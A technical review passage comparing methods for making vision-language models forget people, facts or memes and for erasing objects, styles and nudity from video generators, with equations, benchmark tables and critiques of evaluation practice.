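LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models that appears in many of these experiments, has three parts. The vision encoder turns a picture into vectors, one for each patch. It comes from CLIP, a pair of encoders that learned to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. The projector converts the picture's vectors into the format of the language model's token vectors. The language model then processes the picture and text tokens in one sequence and writes the answer. Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *SineProject*, write LLaVA's projector as

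$$F(x) = W_2\,\phi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$$

where $x$ is a picture vector of 1,024 numbers, $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function and the output has 4,096 numbers. Some robot policies add actions to the same three parts.

A user can ask about a concept with its picture, its name or both. If the user shows the model a photograph of Tom Cruise and asks "Where was this person born?", the question passes through the vision encoder, the projector and the language model. "Where was Tom Cruise born?", asked without a photograph, passes only through the language model, so editing the vision encoder or the projector can't change the answer. Editing the language model can change the answers to both questions, but it often changes only one.

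*PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) used gradient difference to remove 30% of 500 public figures from Qwen3-VL-8B. Multiple-choice accuracy fell from 60.4% to 14.0% on questions with a photograph, but rose slightly, from 60.0% to 62.3%, on text-only questions that named the person. *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse after training only the language model, using only text. The removed material often came back when the full model also saw the picture.

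An edit can also shift the vectors that the projector produces so that they no longer match the language model, which may then misread harmless pictures as well.

### SLUG: one step in one layer

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, edit a single layer of a CLIP encoder. Their method, SLUG, starts with 1,000 to 6,000 captioned pictures of a person and measures how poorly CLIP matches each picture's vector $v_i$ to its caption's vector $t_i$:

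$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \big(1 - \cos(v_i, t_i)\big)$$

The edit should raise this loss, so that the person's face and name no longer match. SLUG computes the gradient once and scores every layer $l$, with weights $\theta_l$, in two ways:

$$\text{importance} = \frac{\|\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\|}{\|\theta_l\|}, \qquad \text{alignment} = \cos\!\big(\nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}},\, \nabla_{\theta_l}\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big)$$

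A good layer has high importance, so a small change to it has a large effect on how the model handles the person. It also has low alignment, so the same change has little effect on how the model handles other pictures. The program shortlists the layers with the best trade-offs and moves one of them along its gradient. A ten-step search finds how far to move it.

Choosing which layer to edit requires both the importance and alignment scores. In a test on CLIP that removed five people, using importance alone reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs from about 60% to 21%, and using alignment alone reduced it to 31%. With both scores, accuracy stayed at 60% and CLIP no longer recognised the removed people. Recognition of other celebrities fell from 61.4% to 58.3%.

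The same edit works on other models that contain CLIP, such as Stable Diffusion, where SLUG changes the text encoder. On UnlearnCanvas, a test with 60 styles and 20 objects, SLUG removed the target object in 75% of pictures, compared with 92% for ESD and 94% for UCE. But it left 78% of the other objects recognisable, compared with 56% for ESD and 39% for UCE. The edit took 39 seconds, while ESD took almost two hours.

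SLUG changes the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Cai and colleagues removed ten celebrities, one at a time, and asked the model to name the person in each of 100 photographs. Average accuracy fell from 99.5% to 2.8%. Scores on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, fell only from 61.3 to 60.2, but the perception score on another test, MME, fell by 13% on average and by 20% after they removed Lady Gaga.

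Cai and colleagues asked about the celebrities only through pictures. The language model's weights stayed the same, so it must still answer text-only questions about Lady Gaga as before. SLUG therefore suits a request to stop the model from recognizing someone's face, but not one to delete biographical facts. Cai and colleagues also caution that adversarial prompts may recover what the edit appears to remove.

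### Tests built from invented people

Researchers rarely know what a model learned about a real person. Many tests therefore plant profiles of invented people by fine-tuning, as the language-model test TOFU does. Guang and colleagues list the sizes of the main tests:

| Test | People | Pictures | Question–answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLMU-Bench | 500 | 1,200 | 20,700 |
| CLEAR | 200 | 3,700 | 4,000 |
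| FIUBench | 400 | 400 | 8,000 |

Each MLLMU-Bench profile has a portrait and 14 multiple-choice questions, seven with the picture and seven in text alone. The benchmark also has free-form and fill-in-the-blank questions. Researchers remove 5%, 10% or 15% of the people from the model, then test it on the rest and on a set of real celebrities. FIUBench has one portrait and about 20 questions per person, and includes attacks designed to recover the answers after removal.

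*CLEAR* (Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues, 2024) adds faces to TOFU's invented authors. The team generated 2,000 faces and matched one to each author by age, gender and ethnicity. A diffusion model then placed the author's face in scenes based on the biography, and GPT-4o wrote the captions. The test has 3,770 captioned pictures and 4,000 text questions. Its forget sets contain 2, 10 or 20 authors, and separate questions cover general visual abilities and 150 real celebrities.

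Planted knowledge allows an exact comparison, because researchers can also train a reference model that never sees the authors in the forget set. On CLEAR's combined score for those authors, the reference model reached 0.19 and the unedited model 0.35, so a good edit should score near 0.19. Training the model to prefer "I don't know" to the old answer (DPO) gave 0.22 and kept the score on other authors at 0.48, close to the original 0.51. Gradient ascent, gradient difference and RMU scored zero on both groups, which means they had ruined the model. Among the 11 methods, removal worked better with pictures and text together than with either alone.

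### MMUnlearner: removing the face and keeping the facts

In *MMUNLEARNER*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025) aim to stop a model from recognising a person in pictures while keeping its ability to answer questions that give the person's name. The edited model should also still understand other pictures.

Gradient difference may disturb weights that the text answers need. MMUnlearner protects these weights with a mask. For each weight, the program squares the gradient of the loss, which measures how strongly the answers depend on that weight. It does this once for picture questions about the target, $S_{\text{target}}$, and once for everything worth keeping, $S_{\text{keep}}$, including text questions about the same person. The mask is

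$$m = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } S_{\text{target}} / S_{\text{keep}} \geq 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and each training step changes the weights in proportion to

$$m \odot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} - \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies weight by weight. If a weight has a squared gradient of 0.04 on the target's pictures and 0.01 on the rest, the ratio is 4 and the forgetting step may change it. With the two values swapped, the ratio is 0.25 and only the retain loss can change it. The mask covers both the vision encoder and the language model, so the gradients determine where the edit happens.

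The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions. All columns except the text column are for questions with a picture.

| Model | Version | MLLMU-Bench, removed people | Same people, text only | MLLMU-Bench, other people | CLEAR, removed authors | CLEAR, other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unedited | 45.8% | 38.4% | 45.2% | 63.3% | 54.0% |
| | Gradient difference | 40.0% | 33.6% | 44.3% | 47.3% | 43.4% |
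| | MMUnlearner | 31.2% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 36.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Unedited | 55.2% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 67.0% | 70.9% |
| | Gradient difference | 54.4% | 52.8% | 38.8% | 63.3% | 71.4% |
| | MMUnlearner | 44.0% | 54.4% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 70.9% |

MMUnlearner removed more than the gradient difference method did in every case, and it usually did less damage. But Qwen2-VL still kept four-fifths of its accuracy on pictures of the removed people in MLLMU-Bench. LLaVA's text answers about those people also got worse, though the method was meant to preserve those answers.

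The mask looks less useful on real people. When Guang and colleagues removed 30% of their public figures from Qwen3-VL-8B, MMUnlearner cut accuracy on picture questions to 14.1% and left text answers intact. Gradient difference, which uses no mask, had almost exactly the same effect. On Gemma3-12B, gradient difference reduced accuracy from 62.7% to 10.7% and left MMBench, a general test of visual abilities, unchanged at 82.5%. MMUnlearner reduced accuracy only to 46.5% and lowered the MMBench score to 75.3%.

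### SineProject: keeping the projector stable

Garg and colleagues trace much of the collateral damage to the projector. They track its condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest effect that equal-sized changes to the weights can have on the output. When this ratio is very high, training easily distorts the projector. During removal with an existing method, SafeEraser, the condition number of the projector's second layer rose above a million.

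SineProject freezes the original projector matrices and adds a bounded correction to each:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \sin(\Delta W)$$

Training updates $\Delta W$, and the sine keeps every correction between −1 and 1. The method works with any forgetting loss. In the experiments, training also updated low-rank adapters in the language model but left the vision encoder fixed.

With the sine, the condition number stayed below 1,000. Garg and colleagues also prove that the bound keeps most of the projector's derivatives from growing without limit. The proof doesn't guarantee a low condition number, because that also depends on the smallest effect. The measurements are therefore stronger evidence than the proof.

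The paper tests SineProject on SafeEraser's benchmark, where a model must refuse harmful questions about pictures and still answer harmless ones. The plain version of the training made LLaVA-1.5-7B refuse every question, harmful or harmless. SafeEraser's own remedy, separate losses for text-only and picture examples, had already reduced refusals of harmless questions to 30.3%. SineProject reduced them further to 25.8%, and on the 13B model from 27.3% to 25.1%. The test measures refusals, and a model can refuse to use knowledge it still has, so these results don't establish the complete forgetting that the paper describes.

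The effect on facts about people was much smaller. With 5% of the MLLMU-Bench people in the forget set, NPO alone lowered LLaVA's accuracy on them from 51.7% to 45.6%, and NPO with SineProject lowered it to 43.3%. Accuracy on the retained people fell from 46.1% to 42.9% with NPO alone and to 43.2% with SineProject. The clearest benefit was on real celebrities, where accuracy stayed at 51.7% with SineProject but fell to 49.5% with NPO alone. Stabilizing the projector can limit side effects, but it adds little forgetting when the forgetting loss is weak.

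### Stochastic Meta-Unlearning: training on text, checking with pictures

Liu and colleagues edit only the language model, but they first prepare it so that the edit will also hold when the model sees pictures. Preparation uses two nested loops. The inner loop takes four forgetting steps on text examples:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \alpha\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta_k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, 3$$

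The outer loop puts the resulting language model back between the original visual parts, $\phi$, and measures forgetting and retention on examples with pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{outer}}(\theta_0) = \lambda_f\,\mathcal{L}_f(\theta_4, \phi) + \lambda_r\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta_4, \phi)$$

The program then backpropagates through the four steps and adjusts the starting weights $\theta_0$ to lower this loss. It repeats the process with randomly chosen targets, so the prepared model should also work for later requests, each of which needs only text examples.

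The targets in the experiments were groups of similar internet memes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B to label memes as hateful or not hateful, then tried to remove that ability for some groups. These are the results for questions with the picture, as label accuracy:

| Method | Qwen, removed memes | Qwen, other memes | InternVL, removed memes | InternVL, other memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
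| Stochastic Meta-Unlearning | 20.8% | 72.3% | 18.2% | 83.4% |
| Gradient difference | 0.9% | 31.2% | 64.1% | 60.3% |
| NPO | 64.2% | 52.1% | 73.3% | 67.7% |
| RMU | 70.1% | 65.1% | 77.1% | 74.5% |

The new method was the only one that separated the two groups on both models. It usually transferred to new groups of memes, but forgetting on Qwen was weaker in a second dataset, on Covid memes, when the picture was present.

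However, with only two labels, guessing would score about 50%. An accuracy of 18% means the model gives the wrong label, or no valid label, for most of the removed memes. A model that had never seen them would do better. If most of the answers are wrong labels, anyone could recover most of the right ones by switching each answer to the other label. It is also unclear whether the method would work for a person, because labelling a meme depends on its message rather than on recognising someone.

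### Copyright, partial removal and repeated requests

*PPU-Bench*, which supplied the results on real public figures, also covers requests to remove only some facts about a person. Its 24,000 questions come from Wikipedia biographies, and the models could already answer them without extra training. In one setting, the model must forget only sensitive facts. In another, it must forget the facts that three language models voted each person would want removed.

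On Qwen3-VL-8B, gradient difference removed sensitive facts both with a picture, where accuracy fell from 65.3% to 34.8%, and in text, where it fell from 60.2% to 31.2%. This may be because the training also required correct answers about the same person, so blocking the person's face would no longer satisfy it. When the facts were chosen individually, gradient difference failed, lowering accuracy with a picture only from 62.5% to 58.9%.

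Guang and colleagues then added a loss that compares facts about the same person. If $\ell_f$ is the model's loss on a fact to forget and $\ell_r$ its loss on a fact to keep, the extra term is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1.5 - (\ell_f - \ell_r)\big)$$

It falls to zero once the unwanted fact's loss exceeds the other's by 1.5. Accuracy on the facts to forget dropped to 23.5% with a picture and 32.3% in text, while accuracy on retained facts stayed close to the original. When the model had to forget everything about a person, showing it new photographs of that person was the most effective of four attacks at recovering the answers.

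Copyright holders would want a model to stop recognizing a character in both images and text, and in every form from cartoons to printed T-shirts. *Erase Persona, Forget Lore* (Kwon, Yun and Kim, 2026) tested this with 20 invented characters and logos and 2,420 questions. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, gradient ascent removed 82% of the key terms from answers about the target, but the fluency score on other characters was only 51, compared with an overall score of 78 before removal. DPO kept the score on other characters at 72 but removed only 11% of the terms.

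In that test, gradient ascent was less effective on questions with a picture than on text-only ones, the opposite of the usual pattern in *PPU-Bench*. Neither kind of question is always harder to unlearn, so a test has to include both. When the forget set grew from 5% to 20% of the data, gradient ascent and NPO removed everything, including the model's ability to answer questions about the remaining characters.

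Deletion requests also arrive one after another. *ICU-Bench* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with 1,000 invented medical reports and labour contracts and 100 successive requests, each covering seven people. Because a model can read a diagnosis from the page, some questions use copies with the private fields masked, so that the model can answer only from memory. Over long sequences, removed information sometimes returned and accuracy on retained people gradually fell. Some methods appeared to remove information well only because the model had broken down.

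### GEMMU: three faults in the usual tests

Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that the usual tests are too easy and sometimes rank methods wrongly. Their benchmark, GEMMU, covers 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits, and addresses three faults in these tests.

Many tests use the same pictures for removal and for measurement, so a model may fail on those photographs and still recognise the person in others. GEMMU trains on five pictures of each concept and tests on ten different ones, with reworded questions. Accuracy on removed concepts could be much higher on the new pictures than on the training ones, and this gap was larger for pictures than for text.

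The copyright test is a partial exception. It also used new pictures and questions, but on LLaVA-1.5-7B its results were nearly the same as on the training examples. GEMMU's small training set may widen the gap, though knowledge from original training may also be harder to remove in general.

**Planted knowledge.** Chew and colleagues used NPO with identical settings on real and invented people and landmarks. Accuracy on the planted facts about the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while accuracy on facts about the real ones declined much more slowly.

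They also give a mathematical argument. Suppose the score for a concept must fall by $\gamma$, and a move of one unit in the space of weights can change it by at most $K$. The weights must then move by at least $\gamma/K$. If moving a distance $d$ lowers the score on other knowledge by at least $\tfrac{\mu}{2}d^2 - \varepsilon_0 d$, the unavoidable damage is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

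which is positive when $\varepsilon_0$ is small enough. Planted knowledge has no such minimum, because a developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. The proof assumes much of its conclusion, since the squared term already makes large changes costly, and Chew and colleagues call that assumption strong. The comparison also leaves something out. In CLEAR or MLLMU-Bench, going back to the old weights would delete the retained people as well. The experiment is therefore better evidence than the proof.

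When a benchmark uses the same learning rate for every method, that choice can determine which method wins. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, RMU clearly beat a method called KL Min at a learning rate of 0.00001, but KL Min won by a wide margin at 0.00005. Rather than use shared settings, GEMMU searches for the best settings for each method, using only the training examples.

The next table shows multiple-choice accuracy on held-out examples for five of the nine methods. SCRUB trains the model to differ from a frozen copy on the forget set and to match it on the retain set. MANU deletes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set.

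| Model | Method | Removed, picture | Removed, text | Retained, picture | Retained, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unedited | 74.9% | 79.9% | 72.3% | 80.0% |
| | Gradient difference | 4.3% | 0.0% | 48.5% | 69.3% |
| | SCRUB | 19.2% | 75.2% | 69.5% | 80.0% |
| | RMU | 4.5% | 74.1% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| | NPO | 72.1% | 79.3% | 69.2% | 77.9% |
| | MANU | 60.1% | 70.4% | 63.8% | 74.8% |
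| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unedited | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| | Gradient difference | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| | SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 87.0% |
| | RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| | NPO | 68.6% | 66.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
| | MANU | 49.7% | 35.6% | 76.3% | 65.1% |

MANU had beaten gradient difference on MLLMU-Bench, but their order reversed on GEMMU. Gradient difference came first with LLaVA and second with Qwen, while MANU came sixth and fifth. SCRUB, another older method, was best with Qwen. RMU almost completely stopped both models from answering questions about the removed pictures but left most of the text answers intact. NPO, still a common choice for language models, came last with both models.

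Chew and colleagues conclude that no method solves the task, and their ranking probably overrates the top methods. It subtracts accuracy on removed concepts from accuracy on retained ones, so a model with 0% accuracy on removed concepts ranks above one that guesses, which would get about 25% with four options. Training on the retain set can also teach the model new facts. A method that trains the model to answer "I don't know" raised LLaVA's accuracy on fill-in-the-blank questions about retained pictures from 40% to 88%. This gain raises the method's score although it has nothing to do with forgetting.

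GEMMU did not include SLUG, MMUnlearner, SineProject or Stochastic Meta-Unlearning, but its objections apply to much of their evidence. MMUnlearner was originally tested on planted people with identical settings for every method, and its advantage over gradient difference disappeared on real people. SineProject's figures for forgetting people also come from planted profiles. Stochastic Meta-Unlearning removed planted labels and ran all the competing methods at one learning rate. SLUG has the best evidence on the first two points, because it removed real celebrities and used test photographs from a different collection than the training pictures. But nobody has compared it with another method on LLaVA, and its edit leaves all of the language model's information about those celebrities in place.

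## Removing objects and styles from every frame of a video

Most open video generators are diffusion models, so some image methods can be reused on them. ESD needs only noise or velocity predictions with and without the prompt, which these models can make for a whole clip at every step. Reuse can still be difficult because the frames influence one another and many of the models have no separate cross-attention layers for text. An edit can also remove an object from most of a clip but let it come back for a few frames.

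### How video generators link frames and read prompts

A video generator denoises all the frames of a clip together, in compressed form. Wan2.1, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, compresses 81 frames into 21 latent frames, each a grid of tokens. Older models such as AnimateDiff add temporal attention to an image generator, using layers in which each part of a frame exchanges information with other frames. Newer ones are video transformers, which treat the clip as one long sequence of tokens connected across space and time. These connections keep a dog's coat the same colour throughout the clip, but if an edit to remove the dog leaves a trace in one frame, they can also spread it to the others.

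Many video transformers read the prompt through joint attention. Text and video tokens form one sequence, and every token has a query, a key and a value:

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{\text{text}};\,Q_{\text{video}}]\,[K_{\text{text}};\,K_{\text{video}}]^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)[V_{\text{text}};\,V_{\text{video}}]$$

The scores between video queries and text keys do the work of cross-attention. But text queries also meet video keys, so the text tokens take in information from the video, and a word's vector changes from layer to layer. UCE assumes that every layer receives the same encoding of a concept. Three open models show how much the entry point varies:

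| Model | How the prompt enters | What an edit to the text's key and value matrices affects |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.1 | Cross-attention | Only the prompt |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | Joint attention, with separate weights for text and video tokens | Only the text tokens, which also carry information from the video |
| CogVideoX | Joint attention, with the same weights for both | Text and video tokens alike |

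Many video models also replace Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, with T5, a language model that encodes whole sentences. In *EraseAnything++*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked up the words closest to "nude" in T5's features and got "lean", "deer" and "girl". A method that chooses related concepts by comparing their T5 features will therefore choose badly.

### Image methods applied directly to Wan2.1

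*FADE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested direct ports of four image methods on the smallest Wan2.1 model, which has 1.3 billion weights. The targets were the ten ImageNet classes from the original ESD test, excluding the tench, a fish, because Wan2.1 draws a duck instead. Each method had to remove all nine remaining classes at once. The edited model then generated 25 clips per class, and an image classifier rated its confidence that the requested object was present in each frame. The presence score is the average of these ratings over frames.

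Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is the video counterpart of FID, and lower scores are better. Li and colleagues measured it on prompts unrelated to the removed objects.

| Version | Presence score | FVD | Increase in FVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 77.8% | 147.3 | – |
| UCE | 71.6% | 181.2 | 23% |
| ESD-x | 66.4% | 220.7 | 50% |
| ESD-u | 63.5% | 253.9 | 72% |
| MACE | 54.0% | 210.1 | 43% |

Even MACE reduced the objects' presence by less than a third, and every method ported to video made unrelated videos worse. In MACE's comparison on Stable Diffusion, the same methods had left between 8% and 27% of objects recognisable.

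Wan2.1 has the cross-attention matrices that UCE and MACE edit, so a lack of them can't explain this. UCE also failed on the image generator Infinity, which has these matrices too. One likely cause is that the rest of the prompt still conveys the object after its name has been edited. MACE is the only one of the four methods that also edits the words around the name, and it removed the most. The number of targets probably matters too. ESD's original test used a separate model for each class, so removing all the classes from one model is harder than the task ESD was designed for.

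### Closed-form edits designed for video

Das Biswas and colleagues presented Instant Concept Erasure (ICE) at CVPR 2026 as a method for both image and video generators. Like UCE, it computes new weights in one step without training. UCE's poor result on Wan2.1 doesn't show that ICE would fail there, because the two methods compute different edits and were tested differently. According to Li and colleagues, earlier video methods, including ICE, removed one concept or one category of unsafe content at a time. They didn't run ICE on Wan2.1, so we don't know whether it could remove nine objects from that model.

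Another closed-form method did take part in their test. Facchiano, Saravalle and colleagues (2025), in *Video Unlearning via Low-Rank Refusal Vector*, start with five pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept, such as "a naked woman with blonde hair" and "a woman with blonde hair". They record the activations of one layer for each pair, $u_i$ with the concept and $s_i$ without it, and average the differences:

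$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(u_i - s_i)$$

This average is the refusal vector. The edit subtracts from every activation $x$ the part that points along it. With $\hat r$ for the vector scaled to length 1, and $\lambda$ for the strength,

$$\tilde x = x - \lambda\,(\hat r^\top x)\,\hat r$$

If $\hat r = (1, 0)$ and $\lambda = 1$, the activation $(3, 4)$ becomes $(0, 4)$, while $(0, 4)$ stays the same. The next layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, so replacing $W$ with $W(I - \lambda \hat r\hat r^\top)$ has the same effect and makes the correction permanent. Unlike UCE, the method needs no anchor.

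Five pairs give a rough estimate, and the average difference for nudity also includes some of the concept "woman". Facchiano and colleagues therefore keep only the part of $r$ that lies along a few directions in which the pair differences vary strongly but activations for neutral prompts, such as those about dogs or trees, vary little.

In the refusal vector's original tests on two safety benchmarks, it reduced the number of unsafe videos from Open-Sora and ZeroScopeT2V by averages of 36.3% and 58.2%. On Wan2.1, Li and colleagues found that it left objects with a presence score of 60.1%. They attribute this to the layer being edited. The edit suits Open-Sora 2.0's separate feed-forward layer for text, but Wan2.1 has only one feed-forward layer per block, and its input is mostly video. In pilot runs, editing that layer with a closed-form solution damaged motion in unrelated clips. The original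 tests also targeted unsafe content, such as pornography and gore, rather than objects.

### T2VUnlearning: one method, three very different results

The first attempts to remove concepts by training left the video model itself unchanged. *VideoEraser* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Liu and Tan edited a text encoder in 2024, using gradient ascent on a set of images. Many video models of the time used the same encoder as an image generator, so one edit could work for both. With an open model, however, a user can undo the edit by restoring the original encoder.

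*T2VUnlearning* (Ye, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains the video transformer itself, using ESD's target with velocities in place of noise. CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo define velocity differently, but the method works for both because each definition converts to a noise prediction by a known rescaling. The training updates small adapters placed after each joint-attention layer.

A plain port of ESD failed on detailed prompts. After an edit that removed "beagle dog", the model still drew a beagle for "a beagle dog running on a grassy lawn". Video models usually receive long, detailed prompts because a language model first expands the user's words. Ye and colleagues therefore use a language model to write detailed prompts about the concept, then train on clips generated from those prompts.

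The added detail may cause the model to unlearn the lawn as well. To prevent this, the method averages the attention scores between the video tokens and the concept's name, and uses the regions above a threshold as a mask. A penalty limits how much the adapters change anything outside the mask. For HunyuanVideo, another loss protects one closely related concept.

Their ablation, which removed nudity from HunyuanVideo, shows what each part contributes. The second column is the share of frames with nudity, and the third is a benchmark score for drawing ordinary objects correctly.

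| Version | Frames with nudity | Ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 78.1% | 88.6 |
| Full method | 12.7% | 87.0 |
| Without detailed prompts | 50.7% | 86.2 |
| Without the mask | 0.5% | 81.8 |
| Without the protected concept | 8.4% | 68.4 |

Ye and colleagues edited CogVideoX-2B to remove one object class at a time. A classifier's accuracy on the removed class fell from 78.4% to 7.6%. Its accuracy on the other nine classes, which the edit should have preserved, fell from 78.4% to 54.0%, a relative drop of almost a third.

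Two other teams have since tested the method on objects. Xie, Liu and Zhang (*Where Concept Erasure Should Occur*, 2026) used CogVideoX-2B and Wan2.2-5B, and Li and colleagues used Wan2.1. The scores aren't fully comparable because each team used its own prompts and detectors.

| Model | Tested by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | The method's developers | 78.4% | 7.6% |
| CogVideoX-2B | Another team | 56.2% | 7.4% |
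| Wan2.2-5B | Another team | 61.8% | 24.5% |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | Another team | 77.8% | 65.7% |

The original result holds up on the original model, though Xie and colleagues also found that image quality there fell from 0.55 to 0.39. The method does worse on the Wan models, perhaps partly because of tuning. It is sensitive to $\eta$, the strength of the negative guidance. Its developers used 7 for all experiments on CogVideoX but 3 for nudity on HunyuanVideo, where a value of 1 would have left 37.9% of frames with nudity. The last row also comes from the test that tried to remove every class from one model. The 65.7% is therefore evidence that the method doesn't transfer easily to a new model and a long list of targets, not that the earlier figure was wrong.

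### EraseAnything++: from the first frame to the rest

EraseAnything++ also trains adapters with ESD's target, on Open-Sora 2.0. It adds a penalty on the attention that the concept's name receives, and a set of losses $\mathcal{L}_p$ to preserve unrelated concepts. The training minimises $\mathcal{L}_e + \lambda\mathcal{L}_p$, where $\mathcal{L}_e$ is the erasing loss, and adjusts the weight $\lambda$ after every step:

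$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; \lambda - \beta\left[\frac{\mathcal{L}_p^{\text{before}} - \mathcal{L}_p^{\text{after}}}{\alpha} + \varepsilon\right]\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated damage. If a step raises the preservation loss by more than $\alpha\varepsilon$, the bracket becomes negative and $\lambda$ grows, so the next step preserves more and erases less. The developer can therefore limit the damage by setting $\varepsilon$ instead of guessing a fixed balance between erasure and preservation.

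The method applies the full set of image losses to the first frame, so that the clip starts clean, and versions of the same losses to the whole clip. Fan and colleagues tested the whole-clip losses on clips with no sign of the object in the first tenth of their frames, measuring the share in which it appeared later, called the drift rate. Adding these losses to the first-frame losses reduced the drift rate from 24.4% to 6.7%.

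EraseAnything++'s comparison with other methods on objects is unusable. It lists results for the unedited Open-Sora, T2VUnlearning and two run-time methods, but all of these figures are identical to the ones Ye and colleagues had published for CogVideoX-2B. EraseAnything++ may well reach the reported 94.2% removal with 76.5% accuracy on other classes, but readers can't tell from the table how that compares with anything else on the same model.

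### Corrections at run time

VideoEraser corrects each generation in two places without changing the model's weights. It first looks for the words in the prompt that evoke the concept, by masking each word in turn and measuring how far the prompt's average vector moves away from the concept. If the distance grows by more than a set margin, it projects the concept's direction out of that word's vector.

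The second correction changes the guidance formula. With $\epsilon$ for the prediction without a prompt, $\epsilon_p$ for the prediction with the adjusted prompt and $\epsilon_c$ for the one with the concept's name, the model uses

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon + w\,[(\epsilon_p - \epsilon) - \mu\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon)]$$

The last term pushes the clip away from the concept. The program sets $\mu$ from the difference between $\epsilon_p$ and $\epsilon_c$, averaged over all frames. The averaging makes transitions smoother, but a frame in which the object is unusually strong gets no larger $\mu$ than the others.

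On AnimateDiff, Xu and colleagues reduced the presence of removed objects from 77.4% to 3.5%, while the presence of other objects fell from 71.8% to 60.1%. Most of the removal came from the guidance. In a separate ablation that started at 73.9%, adjusting the words alone left 48.4%, guidance alone left 11.9%, and both together left 3.9%. Generation took 1.4 times as long.

VideoEraser was also the strongest competitor in the Wan2.1 test, with a presence score of 15.5%, but it raised FVD by 38%. Lost motion may explain part of that increase. On Open-Sora, Fan and colleagues found real movement in 19.4% of VideoEraser's clips, compared with 57.6% for the unedited model. The usual smoothness score still rose from 98.2 to 99.1, because nearly identical frames score as smooth. Tests of video removal therefore need to measure motion directly.

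CLEAR, a method by Xie and colleagues, removes concepts inside the T5 text encoder, before the video model has produced anything. To choose which layer to correct, it searches during training for the encoder block where the concept separates most clearly from everything else. A sparse autoencoder splits that block's activations into features. CLEAR compares the features for prompts such as "a stunt performer with a parachute over a desert landscape" with those for the same prompts without the parachute, then subtracts the features specific to the parachute prompts, multiplied by a strength $\gamma$.

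On Wan2.2-5B, CLEAR lowered the share of frames containing the object to be removed from 61.8% to 12.8%, about half the share that remained with T2VUnlearning. On CogVideoX-2B, the share was about 7% with either method, but CLEAR harmed image quality less.

The evidence for a single best layer is weaker. For the parachute, the search chose block 6, which left a parachute in 18.4% of frames. That is close to the best result from testing every fourth block by hand, 15.8% at block 8. For the springer dog, the search chose block 2, while block 12 did best in the manual test, and both worked well. A sweep for nudity suggests a trade-off between removing the concept and following the prompt. Corrections in the first 16 blocks left nudity in 1.5% to 11.2% of frames, but the clips barely matched the prompt. Corrections in blocks 18 to 22 preserved much more of the prompt but left nudity in 13% to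 33% of frames. Strength mattered just as much, since raising $\gamma$ from 8 to 10 cut the remaining nudity from 28.4% to 11.1%.

### FADE: a closed-form edit, adapters and a router

FADE combines several of these ideas. Its first stage is UCE's edit with two changes for video. A moving object often appears in phrases such as "parachute drifting", whose encoding differs from that of the bare name, so the edit targets the average of the name and four such phrases. The second change varies the edit's strength during generation. Where $W_0$ is the original matrix and $W_e$ the edited one, the model uses

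$$W(t) = (1 - a(t))\,W_0 + a(t)\,W_e$$

The value of $a$ is 1 during the noisier part of the process, when the layout forms, and falls to 0.2 by the end, when the model refines textures. Using the full edit at every step made textures too sharp.

The calculation takes about a minute, but the objects remain largely visible in the resulting videos. The second stage therefore trains an adapter for each concept. Each adapter adds two terms to the output of a feed-forward layer:

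$$\Delta W x = B_0D_0x + B_1\big(\phi(f, t) \odot D_1x\big)$$

The first term is an ordinary low-rank adapter. In the second, a small network $\phi$ with 290 weights uses the frame's position $f$ and the denoising step $t$ to strengthen or weaken parts of the correction.

Training uses ESD's target, computed from the model after the closed-form edit, and adds three losses. The first averages the error over the three worst frames, so that a single bad frame isn't averaged out by the good ones. The second keeps the model's predictions steady on neutral prompts and on prompts about the other removed concepts. The third discourages abrupt changes in $\phi$ between frames, which would cause flicker.

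The gate $\phi$ doesn't take image content as input, so it can learn that objects tend to reappear at certain positions in a clip, but it can't detect that a parachute is reappearing in a particular frame. It is trained on clips of five latent frames and then applied to 21, with positions rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

A router decides which adapters to use. It compares every token of the prompt with every token of a concept's name and takes the highest similarity $s$. The adapter's strength is then

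$$g = \sigma\!\left(\frac{s - \tau}{T}\right)$$
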